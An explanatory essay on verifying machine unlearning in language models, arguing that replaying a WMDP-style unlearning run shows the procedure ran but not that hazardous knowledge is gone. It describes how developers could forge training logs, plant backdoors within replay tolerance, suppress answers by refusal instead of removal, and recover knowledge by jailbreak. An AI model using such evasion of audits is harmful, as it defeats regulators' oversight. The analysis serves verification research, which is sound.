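# Why replaying an approximate unlearning run does not prove that the knowledge is gone

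## Unlearning runs and the records kept of them

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a machine-learning model learned in training, such as one person's records, a copyrighted novel or a body of dangerous technical knowledge. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) defines the task as removing the influence of specific training samples, ideally leaving a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Privacy concerns drove much of the early work, which mostly dealt with single samples or facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addressed whole domains instead, namely the parts of biology and computer security that would help someone plan an attack.

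A developer can record every step of an unlearning run, and an outside party can rerun those steps to check that the record is accurate. How much this check proves about the resulting model depends on how training and unlearning change a model.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers inside the function. Researchers often test unlearning on smaller models with about seven billion weights. Whatever a model learned in training is stored in its weights, so there is no separate file of facts from which a developer could delete a line.

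The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given text. The lower the probability the model gives to the words that actually come next, the higher the loss.

Training lowers the loss through a long series of *gradient steps*. At each step the training program takes a small batch of texts, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss on that batch, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step in essentially this form:

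$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t; x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, $x_1, \dots, x_b$ are the texts in the batch, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the step worsen the model's predictions on the batch. Gradient ascent, a simple and common unlearning method, is based on this change.

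A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during the run. Replay relies on the fact that someone who has a checkpoint, the next batch and the settings can compute the next checkpoint themselves, up to small numerical differences between machines.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The *forget set* is the data or knowledge that the developer wants to remove from the model. The *retain set* is the data on which the model should perform as before.

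*Exact unlearning* means retraining the model, or the affected part of it, without the forget set. Write $A$ for the training algorithm, $D$ for the full training data, $D_f$ for the forget set and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. The procedure is exact if

$$U(A(D), D, D_f) \quad \text{and} \quad A(D \setminus D_f)$$

have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, in the initial weights and the order of the data, so that even two honest retrainings give different models. Mercuri and colleagues apply the condition to the model's outputs. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, apply it to the weights.

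Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies the definition, but developers look for alternatives because it is expensive. In 2022, Mercuri and colleagues estimated that training a modern deep-learning model could take up to several weeks and cost up to millions of dollars. A service that receives deletion requests would have to pay that repeatedly. SISA, the best known of the cheaper exact methods, divides the training data into separate shards and trains one sub-model on each, so the developer has to retrain only the sub-model whose shard held the deleted data. But the developer must have built the system that way from the start, and Thudi and colleagues note that even the reduced cost may be too high for some.

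*Approximate unlearning* starts from the trained model and changes its weights directly, aiming at a model that behaves as if it lacked the forget set. For language models this usually means a short stretch of further training with two goals at once. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give the general form, here in slightly simplified notation:

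$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x; w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x; w)\big]$$

The first term rewards bad performance on the forget set $D_f$, and the second penalises damage on the retain set $D_r$. Methods differ mainly in the first term. For example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random vector, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes.

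Cost is not the only obstacle to retraining a model without a body of knowledge. If a customer asks a company to delete her records, the company can in principle list the rows and retrain without them. Nobody has such a list for knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible, which may have reached the model through thousands of papers, textbooks and forum posts. The forget set in these runs is therefore a stand-in for the domain. Li and colleagues used biology papers from PubMed and passages about hacking from GitHub. Zhu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, write textbook chapters about the domain and kept the 20,000 longest sentences. In their experiments, this synthetic forget set often worked nearly as well as the one that experts had assembled. Because an unlearning run can use text that was never in the model's original training data, the phrase "removing the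 forget set" is rather misleading. The developer wants to remove what the model learned from other documents, and hopes that the effect of the run will extend to that knowledge.

### What a transcript contains, and who would want one

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use the term *training transcript* for the record that a developer gives to a verifier. It contains the training data in the order of use, the training code, settings such as the learning rate, the random seeds and a series of checkpoints. The seeds let a verifier reproduce the original run's random choices. The idea grew out of Proof-of-Learning, an earlier scheme in which a developer shows that it did the work of training a model. Thudi and colleagues adapted the same kind of log to unlearning. In the transcript of an approximate unlearning run, the starting weights are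 those of the original model, and the data are the batches from the forget and retain sets.

Regulators and customers might ask for such a record because, as Choi and colleagues note, they currently have to trust a developer's account of its training data. A regulator might have allowed a model's release only on condition that some dangerous capability was removed. A company that builds on someone else's model might want the same assurance before it takes on the liability. People who asked for their data to be deleted might want a record too. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), points to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets individuals request the erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances, such as after they withdraw consent. Mercuri and colleagues propose that every unlearning algorithm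 come with a "certificate of unlearning", which in practice should give auditors enough information to recreate past removals.

The person who asked for deletion is unlikely to run the replay herself, because a full transcript exposes the developer's weights and data. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier whom the developer can trust to keep the weights and data secure. Hazardous knowledge requires even more trust, since the transcript includes the original model, which still contains the dangerous knowledge, and a forget set that covers the subject. In practice the verifier would have to be an auditor or a public body acting for everyone else.

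### A running case

Suppose a developer has a language model with seven billion weights that can answer questions about hazardous facts in biology and computer security. The developer builds a forget set on those subjects and a retain set of ordinary encyclopedia text, then runs 300 steps of an approximate unlearning method. Afterwards the model does little better than chance on a test of the hazardous facts, while its general abilities look much the same. The developer gives the verifier the complete transcript. The verifier reruns all 300 steps from the recorded original weights and finds that every checkpoint matches.

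The case closely follows an experiment by Li and colleagues. They released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, 4,157 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge indirectly, by asking about its precursors and components. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. They then applied an unlearning method they called CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model. Later papers cite the same work as the source of RMU.

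| Test (accuracy of Zephyr-7B) | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 58.5% | 57.0% |

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this set-up, testing its method on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP texts as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

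Three hundred steps is an ordinary length for such a run. Li and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000 gradient updates while searching for good settings. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), which compares three methods on smaller tasks, caps its runs at between 10 and 500 steps. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 7.8 seconds per step for RMU on a benchmark about forgetting books, so 300 steps would take about 40 minutes. A larger model or a slower machine would change the figure, but training a large model from scratch takes weeks on a great deal of hardware.

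Storage is manageable too. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a seven-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes, so saving one after every step would take roughly four terabytes. The total could be far lower, because Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update only three of the model's layers, and a developer who did the same would need to save the other layers only once.

The unlearning run in this example is short, while the literature on transcripts mostly concerns long runs. Choi and colleagues reject full re-execution as a general solution for training runs because a government verifier would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. A verifier of ordinary training therefore re-executes only a small sample of the steps, and will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few data points. Here the verifier can check every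 step, so incomplete checking would not explain a replay's failure to show that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

### Two claims

A developer who presents a verified transcript may be claiming either that the unlearning procedure was run or that the knowledge is absent. The first claim means that the recorded starting weights, data and code produced the final weights. The second is about what those weights contain, regardless of how they were produced.

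Thudi and colleagues make much the same distinction. They require that the unlearning procedure have the properties needed to ensure removal, and that the developer supply auditable evidence of having implemented it correctly. Replaying a run provides evidence for the second requirement but cannot establish the first, which requires mathematical analysis of the procedure or experiments on it.

The two claims are easy to run together because in exact unlearning they lie so close. Xue and colleagues describe logs whose purpose is to show that a model has genuinely forgotten specific data, and they give two conditions for such a log. Each step must be reproducible, and no batch may contain forgotten data:

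$$d_t \cap D_f = \emptyset \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where $d_t$ is the data used at step $t$. For a model retrained from scratch this makes good sense. If the forget set entered at no step, and the run began from random weights, then the model had no chance to learn from it.

The running case breaks the second condition by design, because the run repeatedly feeds the forget set to the model. It also starts from weights that already hold the hazardous knowledge, whereas a retraining run would start from random weights. Reproducing all 300 steps gives the verifier excellent grounds for the first claim. To establish the second claim, the verifier also needs an argument about what 300 such steps do to knowledge already in the weights.

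## What a successful replay establishes

Replay comes from a scheme for settling who trained a model. A thief who has copied a model's weights can claim to have trained them, and nobody can tell from the weights alone who did. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the real trainer keep a log during training, which a thief could not fake with less computation than the training itself takes. The paper also proposes the log for companies that spread a training run over machines they do not trust. In both uses the log is evidence about a computation, and it does not matter what information the finished model contains.

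### The log and the check

Proof-of-learning works in five steps.

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every $k$ steps. For every step it also records which examples were in the batch, a digital fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from. If the developer claims a random start, the verifier runs a statistical test for that. If the run started from an already trained model, the developer must supply an earlier log for that model.
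3. The verifier calculates how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. Within each pass through the training data, it selects the segments with the largest moves.
4. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the $k$ recorded steps on the recorded data, and so obtains its own version of the checkpoint at the end.
5. The verifier measures the distance between its own version and the recorded one. If the distance exceeds a tolerance $\delta$, it rejects the log.

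The last step needs a tolerance because two runs of the same program on the same data rarely give identical weights. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained for 200 passes through 50,000 pictures. They compared it with the distance between two models that started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders. When they repeated a single step from a saved checkpoint, the result differed from the original by about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, the difference was about 95% of that distance.

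A verifier who reran all of training in one go would end up with weights almost as far from the recorded ones as from those of an unrelated model. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the difference only to about 57%, and they slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The verifier therefore starts each segment from a recorded checkpoint, which gives errors little time to build up.

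The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the yardstick distance. For an ownership dispute, that leaves a wide range of acceptable values. An unlearning run needs a much tighter one, because 300 steps on an already trained model probably move the weights far less than the distance between two independently trained models. With a loose tolerance, a verifier could accept the transcript of a run that never took place. Choi and colleagues use a measure that avoids this problem, because it divides the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the segment:

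$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\big)} < \epsilon$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's own result.

### How much a sample of checks can catch

Jia and colleagues have the verifier check the largest updates because updates in an honest run tend to be small, while a developer who cheats usually has to include a large one. But a developer who knows this rule can try to keep the updates in its false segments small. Selecting segments at random removes this advantage, provided the developer cannot predict which ones the verifier will pick.

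If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false and the verifier checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If 5% of the segments are false, the chance that 60 checks catch at least one is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. This chance does not depend on the length of the run, so 60 checks work as well for a million segments as for a thousand. If only 1% are false, 60 checks catch one about 45% of the time, and the verifier needs about 300 checks to reach 95%.

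A developer may need only one false segment to cheat. Choi and colleagues simulate a "gluing" attack, in which the developer joins the first part of one run to the last part of another and reports them as one run. Only the segment at the join is false. The verifier can look for a sudden jump in the weights there, but the developer can disguise it by inserting invented checkpoints that cross the gap in smaller moves. In the running case, a random selection of 60 of the 300 steps would include a particular false step only 20% of the time. Because the run is short, it is better for the verifier to replay all of it.

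### What full replay proves

Suppose the verifier does so, with a checkpoint after every step. Write $w_t$ for the recorded weights after $t$ steps, $x_t$ for the batch recorded for the next step, $g$ for the recorded update rule with all its settings, $d$ for the distance measure and $\epsilon$ for the tolerance. In the terms that Thudi and colleagues use to define a valid log, the replay succeeds if

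$$d\big(w_{t+1},\, g(w_t, x_t)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } t = 0, \dots, 299.$$

In words, the recorded procedure, applied to the recorded inputs, yields the recorded weights within the tolerance.

A developer that ran a different method from the one it described, or stopped after 50 steps, would find it very hard to pass the replay. The replay also guards against a developer training the model on the benchmark questions themselves until it gives wrong answers to those and nothing else, which would spoil any later test. This extra training would normally change the checkpoints by more than a tight tolerance allows.

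But the inequality contains no term for the hazardous knowledge, and it holds for any update rule $g$, whether or not the rule removes anything. Suppose the developer sets the learning rate to a millionth of its usual value. The weights hardly move and the model answers questions about hazardous facts as well as before, yet replay succeeds at every step. A competent verifier would object to the strange learning rate in the transcript, but only because of what they know about unlearning methods, since the replay itself went perfectly. With an ordinary learning rate and a published method, the verifier still can't tell from the replay whether the knowledge is gone, and nothing in the settings looks wrong.

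Even as evidence about the computation, a successful replay shows only that each checkpoint is a plausible result of the step before it. Thudi and colleagues point out that the distance between two checkpoints reduces a very long list of numbers to a single one, so many different checkpoints would pass at each step. A developer could therefore nudge the weights in a direction of its choosing by less than the tolerance. Choi and colleagues concede that their own methods cannot detect very small changes to the weights, and that such changes could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

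Replay takes the recorded starting weights $w_0$ as given. In the running case, the verifier has to confirm separately that these weights belong to the model the developer claims to have treated, and that the final weights are the ones in the released product. Jia and colleagues would ask for an earlier log that shows how the original model was produced, but for a model with hazardous knowledge, that log would also show how the model acquired that knowledge.

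### Fixing the data in advance

A successful replay shows that the recorded data could have produced the recorded weights, but it does not rule out that other data could have produced them too. Choi and colleagues address this gap with proof-of-training-data, which is meant to convince a verifier which data went into a model. They assume a more determined cheat than Jia and colleagues do, because a thief has no reason to spend more on faking a log than training would cost, whereas a developer with something to hide from a regulator might.

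Their main addition is a rule for the random seed, which the developer must calculate from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins pieces of data end to end, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short, random-looking fingerprint. The seed determines the order in which the run uses the examples. If the developer changes one character in any example, the seed and the entire order change.

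The rule is meant to block a fraud in which a developer who knows the weights at some step constructs a batch of examples that pushes them wherever it likes. The developer has to choose its data before it knows the order, and therefore before it knows what the weights will be when a given example comes up. Choi and colleagues do not claim a full proof that this works. They knew of no way to construct examples that push the weights the same way in almost any run, but it may be possible. The developer also still chooses $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number that lets it repeat an experiment with different seeds, and this freedom would matter for an unlearning method whose guarantee depends on random noise.

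In ordinary training the seed also determines the starting weights, but an unlearning run has to start from the original model. The rule for the data order can still apply. Choi and colleagues allow for training on a sequence of datasets, with a new seed for each, so the developer could treat the forget and retain sets together as one more dataset.

Their other addition is a cheap test of whether the developer really used the recorded examples when it says it did. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades over the rest of the run. For an example $d$, weights $W$ and a set $D_v$ of texts held back from training, they measure

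$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W),$$

which is how much lower the loss is on $d$ than on comparable texts the model has not seen. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, this number peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained the example. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the examples, and the new checks together cost about 1.3% of the original training. The test exposed invented checkpoints and could reveal that a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment.

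The memorization test failed to detect secretly added data, because a verifier cannot test the model on texts the verifier does not know about. Repeating the affected segments did reveal the additions, even when the extra data made up only 5% of a segment. Full replay is therefore the stronger check for a short unlearning run. The memorization test would also have to look for a rise in the loss, since gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the forget set.

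This memorization test compares neighbouring checkpoints of one run to find out when the developer used a text. It cannot show whether the model still holds the hazardous knowledge, because that knowledge was in the model before the run began.

### Fingerprints in place of checkpoints

Saving a full checkpoint after every step of a long training run would take a lot of storage. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces most of the checkpoints with small summaries called sketches. At every update, the developer's system multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns and records a fingerprint of the result $\theta Q$. A false change to the weights normally changes the sketch. A change that leaves the sketch intact has to alter many weights at once, so comparing a randomly chosen weight is more likely to catch it.

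The system also replays a random sample of the updates, 1% of them in the experiments. It decides whether to replay each update only after recording the sketches from before and after that update, so the developer cannot cheat only on the updates that won't be replayed. Liu and Sharma report that the system made training a model with 2.02 billion weights take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. They also searched for harmful changes that the sketch would miss. On a model with 100 million weights, the sketch detected every altered version they reported.

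Liu and Sharma's practical version depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the developer cannot tamper with the program that writes the records or forge its output, even though the program runs on the developer's own machine. The second concerns the number of false updates. Even if replay always exposes a false update, a 1% sample will miss a single one 99 times out of 100. If all 300 steps in the running case were false, the sample would include at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Sampling therefore gives good protection for a run with many thousands of updates, but for a short unlearning run it is worse than replaying everything.

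The scheme can also determine exactly whether a run used a particular text. For an unlearning run, it would show that the run used every text in the forget set.

To make the scheme usable for fine-tuning, Liu and Sharma make no claim about what the starting weights contain, reasoning that the verifier has those weights and can inspect them. This is sensible if the concern is that a developer added undeclared data later in training, but in the running case the hazardous knowledge is already in the starting weights.

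### Forged transcripts

Thudi and colleagues made a different argument against using such logs for unlearning. They showed that a developer might produce a log that passes replay but lists different data from what the developer used, which they call forging.

A training log can pass replay even if it omits a record the model was trained on, because a training step depends only on the average gradient over the batch, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose a customer asks a company to delete her record. The company finds every step in the original training log whose batch contained the record, and for each one looks for a substitute batch without it that would have moved the weights in almost the same way. Then it edits the log to show the substitute batches, leaving the checkpoints unchanged. The edited log passes replay within the tolerance, so the company can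 claim to have trained the model without her record.

Jia and colleagues relied on the difficulty of faking a whole log. Doing so is hard for a thief, who has only the final weights. But a developer already has a complete, genuine log, so it has to fake only the steps that involve the deleted record.

The mathematics shows when forging should be easiest. Let $\mu$ be the average result of a step over the whole distribution from which the examples come, $\sigma^2$ the spread of the results for single examples, and $b$ the batch size. For a random batch $\hat{x}$,

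$$\Pr\big(\lVert g(w, \hat{x}) - \mu \rVert \ge \epsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}.$$

As batches get larger, their results cluster more tightly around the same average. If two batches' results are each within $\epsilon$ of that average, they are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, so one batch can be substituted for the other. Thudi and colleagues conclude that for any fixed tolerance above zero, there are datasets that a developer can forge with entirely different data.

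Many researchers had called a model unlearned if training without the deleted data could have produced its weights. If forging is possible, training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights. By that definition, a model trained with the record would have unlearned it before anyone did anything to the model. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that neither the weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can show whether unlearning took place, and that unlearning is a property of the algorithm the developer ran.

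The argument is strongest for the kind of claim it was made to address, that a particular record did not contribute to a model. It is weaker for claims about what a model knows, such as whether it can explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible. A forged log might persuade a verifier that the developer never used a certain paper, but the model would still answer questions about transmissibility. The argument therefore does not show that the weights are irrelevant to claims about knowledge, and a verifier checking such claims has good reason to examine the weights.

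### Does forging work in practice?

The experimental evidence comes from a small test by Thudi and colleagues on LeNet5, a simple network that recognises handwritten digits. To forge a step, they drew many random batches that left out the deleted image and kept the one whose result came closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about $10^{-6}$ in 100 trials, before any hardware noise. Even when they drew the substitutes from a pool of only 1,000 images, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$.

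These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because a step with a small learning rate and a large batch may move the weights very little, and then almost any substitute gives a small absolute error. Dividing the error by the length of the step, as Choi and colleagues do, is a stricter test. Larger batches reduced the error by orders of magnitude, while a bigger pool of candidates or a search that swapped single images helped only slightly. Forging therefore seems to have worked mainly because large batches of similar images resemble one another.

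That would make an unlearning run on hazardous knowledge harder to forge. The mathematical result assumes that the original and substitute examples come from the same distribution. A developer might well be able to replace one virology paper with another, but replacing virology papers with encyclopedia articles would require two quite different kinds of text to have the same effect on the weights, which the result gives no reason to expect. Thudi and colleagues left language models to future work and acknowledged that a particular verification scheme might withstand their attack.

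Choi and colleagues claim that their rule for ordering the data prevents forged transcripts, because a forger has to choose substitutes after seeing the weights, and any substitution changes the seed and scrambles the order of all the data. This argument is convincing as long as the verifier requires the rule from the start and can tell the prescribed order from others. Without such a rule, forging remains a serious concern. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work on forging in verified unlearning and treats the random choice of batches as a weakness that a dishonest developer can exploit, even while supplying a cryptographic proof of retraining.

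In their original paper, Thudi and colleagues were less hopeful about technical fixes. Forbidding changes to a log would not help, because the developer could rerun the computation with the substitute data and produce a new log. Cryptographic methods can prove which examples went into a computation, but the developer could have chosen those examples in order to forge. The researchers suggested controlling where the data come from, but left the details open.

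Suppose these problems are solved, and the verifier in the running case is certain that the developer applied the stated method to the stated forget set for 300 steps. This meets Thudi and colleagues' condition of correct execution. An honest developer can still fail their other condition if the method does not remove knowledge.

### A proof of execution without replay

ZK-APEX shows the separation between the two conditions unusually clearly because it needs no replay and uses no random batches. Maheri and colleagues consider a company that sends a model to many phones, each of which adapts its copy to the owner's private data. The company later wants to remove the influence of certain training data from all the copies. Each phone carries out the unlearning, and the company wants to verify it without seeing the private model.

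The company estimates which weights matter most for the forget set and publishes a *mask*, a list of weights that every phone must set to zero. Each phone applies the mask, then adjusts its remaining weights by a fixed formula to recover the accuracy lost on its owner's data.

The phone supports this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The phone first commits to its inputs, so it can't change them afterwards, and then produces a file that the company can check. Such proofs are usually too slow for a whole training run, but the mask and the formula need only one fixed calculation. Maheri and colleagues report that a proof for an image classifier takes about two hours to generate, uses less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory and produces a file of about 400 megabytes.

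In their notation, the proof establishes that

$$\theta_u = U(\theta_p; \Psi),$$

where $\theta_p$ is the phone's model before unlearning, $\theta_u$ the model afterwards, $\Psi$ the public mask and $U$ the agreed procedure. This is a statement of the same kind as the one that full replay supports, with much less need to trust either party.

Maheri and colleagues define successful forgetting by a different condition. They compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference $\theta^\star$, a model trained without the forget set $D_f$ and then adapted to the same owner's data. Forgetting succeeds if the two models make sufficiently similar predictions on the forget set:

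$$\frac{1}{|D_f|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_f} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x; \theta_u) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x; \theta^\star)\big) \le \varepsilon_f$$

$\mathrm{KL}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and $\varepsilon_f$ is the largest average difference that counts as success. Building the reference requires both the company's remaining training data and the owner's private data. In real use neither party has both, so neither can check the condition. Maheri and colleagues use the reference only in offline evaluation and state that it has no role in the cryptographic verification.

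Suppose the company misjudges which weights matter and publishes a mask that leaves most of the unwanted information in place. An honest phone zeroes the listed weights, makes the adjustment and generates its proof. The company finds the proof valid because the phone did what it was asked to do. The equation for $\theta_u$ holds whether or not the mask removes the information, and better cryptography would only make the company more certain that the phone had applied the mask.

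## What it could mean for knowledge to be gone

Before a verifier can judge whether a method removes knowledge, the verifier and the developer have to agree on what would count as removal. A developer who says that a hazardous fact is gone from a model could mean any of these:

- The model does not state the fact when someone asks for it.
- Nobody can read the fact from the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text.
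- The weights carry no information about the fact.
- The model is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained reference, one trained without the forget set.
- Recovering the fact from the model costs as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

### Answers and activations

The easiest test is to question the model. In the running case it is also the only test so far, since the developer can show only that the model answers the WMDP questions little better than chance. This is reasonable evidence if the worry is that ordinary users will come across the information by accident. But a model trained to refuse every question about pathogens would also pass, even though the knowledge had not been removed. Researchers call it *suppression* when a model stops showing the knowledge but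 its weights still hold information from which someone could recover it.

Even without a refusal, a wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more three ordinary language models knew than they expressed. For each question $q$ they collected correct answers $a$ and plausible wrong answers $\tilde{a}$, and formed the set $\Omega$ of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Given a method $S$ for scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

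$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\big]$$

Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect knowledge would give 1. The "external" scores used only the probabilities the model assigns to words. The "internal" score came from a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers from its training.

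Across about 1,700 questions about facts such as who married whom or who wrote a book, the internal score showed on average 40% more knowledge than the external ones. The gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. None of these models had undergone unlearning. If a gap this large can arise without anyone trying to hide anything, a verifier can't infer much when a model fails to give an answer that its developer has trained it not to give.

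A failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) notes that probes on models treated with RMU do not reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a restriction, can still extract the information. Activations depend on the input as well as the weights. RMU scrambles the activations on text that resembles the forget set, so a probe applied to those activations may find little, while a differently worded prompt can still elicit information stored in the weights.

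### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights themselves. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, which is 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the year were 1949 and the training texts had said so. They may differ by chance, as they do between any two training runs, but not because of the year.

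Write $\theta$ for the weights after training, $U$ for the unlearning process and $Y$ for the answer, treated as a random quantity. The process fully removes the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits.

To see how strict this is, imagine that a coin toss decides between 1948 and 1949 and that every text in the training data follows the result. The developer trains the model, runs the unlearning and hands the final weights to someone who has to name the year. The condition holds only if no method of examining the weights, however expensive, lets this person do better than 50%. Suppose instead that some method is right 75% of the time. Then the weights carry at least

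$$1 + 0.75 \log_2 0.75 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19$$

bits about the answer, out of a possible 1.

Recovering the knowledge once is enough to refute a claim that it was removed, but a failed attempt proves little because a better method might succeed. Deeb and Roger estimate how much information remains by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing whether it also recovers others that can't be guessed from them. They acknowledge that a model could pass this test and still hold the information.

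An approximate unlearning run can also add information to the weights, because the forget set usually states the answer. Gradient ascent on a sentence that gives the year as 1948 lowers the probability of 1948. If that probability falls far below those of 1947 and 1949, anyone who compares the three can tell which year the developer wanted to remove. For the same reason, a score well below chance on a multiple-choice test is a sign of knowledge. The model in the running case scores close to 25%, which is consistent with ignorance, but a model that always picks option A would score about the same.

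### Comparison with a model that never had it

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) and Ren et al. require only that the unlearned model behave like the retrained reference. Comparing behaviour is a weaker test than comparing weights, because two models can give the same outputs on the tested inputs and differ on others.

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence for comparing an unlearned model with an honestly retrained one. One is a proof that unlearning and honest retraining produce nearly the same distribution of models. The other is a set of *readout functions*, measurements an opponent might use to tell the two models apart, such as accuracy, a test for whether a text was in the training data, or the time the model takes to relearn the forget set.

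Experiments by Hsu and colleagues show that an unlearned model can match a retrained one on the obvious measurements and still differ from it on slightly altered inputs. They tested image classifiers on forget images with changes too small to notice. The unlearned model still recognised some of the altered images that a retrained model got wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, more than 7% of the forget images showed such "residual knowledge". Hsu and colleagues also prove that such disagreement is inevitable when the inputs have many dimensions, but the proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which is a strong assumption about models that are supposed to be alike. The experiments are better evidence, though they concern images and not language.

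A model can fail this comparison even if the knowledge is gone. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that unlearning on the WMDP material leaves traces detectable in a model's outputs. A retrained reference would have no such traces, so the two models can be told apart, but the traces could come from damage caused by unlearning rather than from remaining knowledge.

Comparing how much training it takes to recover a fact with how much it takes to teach it is closer to what an attacker cares about. In a *relearning test*, someone trains the unlearned model further and measures how quickly the fact returns. Deeb and Roger mainly object that such tests lack a reliable baseline. If the fact comes back after 50 steps, nobody knows whether 50 is few or many without giving the same training to a model that never had the fact. That control has to match the unlearned model in other respects,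 because a model that already knows a lot of biology will probably learn a missing biological fact faster than one that knows none. Some methods also deliberately slow further training, so a developer could use one to delay recovery without removing anything.

### What survives perfect retraining

Retraining without the forget set is often called the gold standard, but it guarantees only that particular texts were absent. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how much this achieves:

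1. They trained language models from scratch, with sizes up to 2.8 billion weights.
2. They took the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of every training document and kept the passages whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

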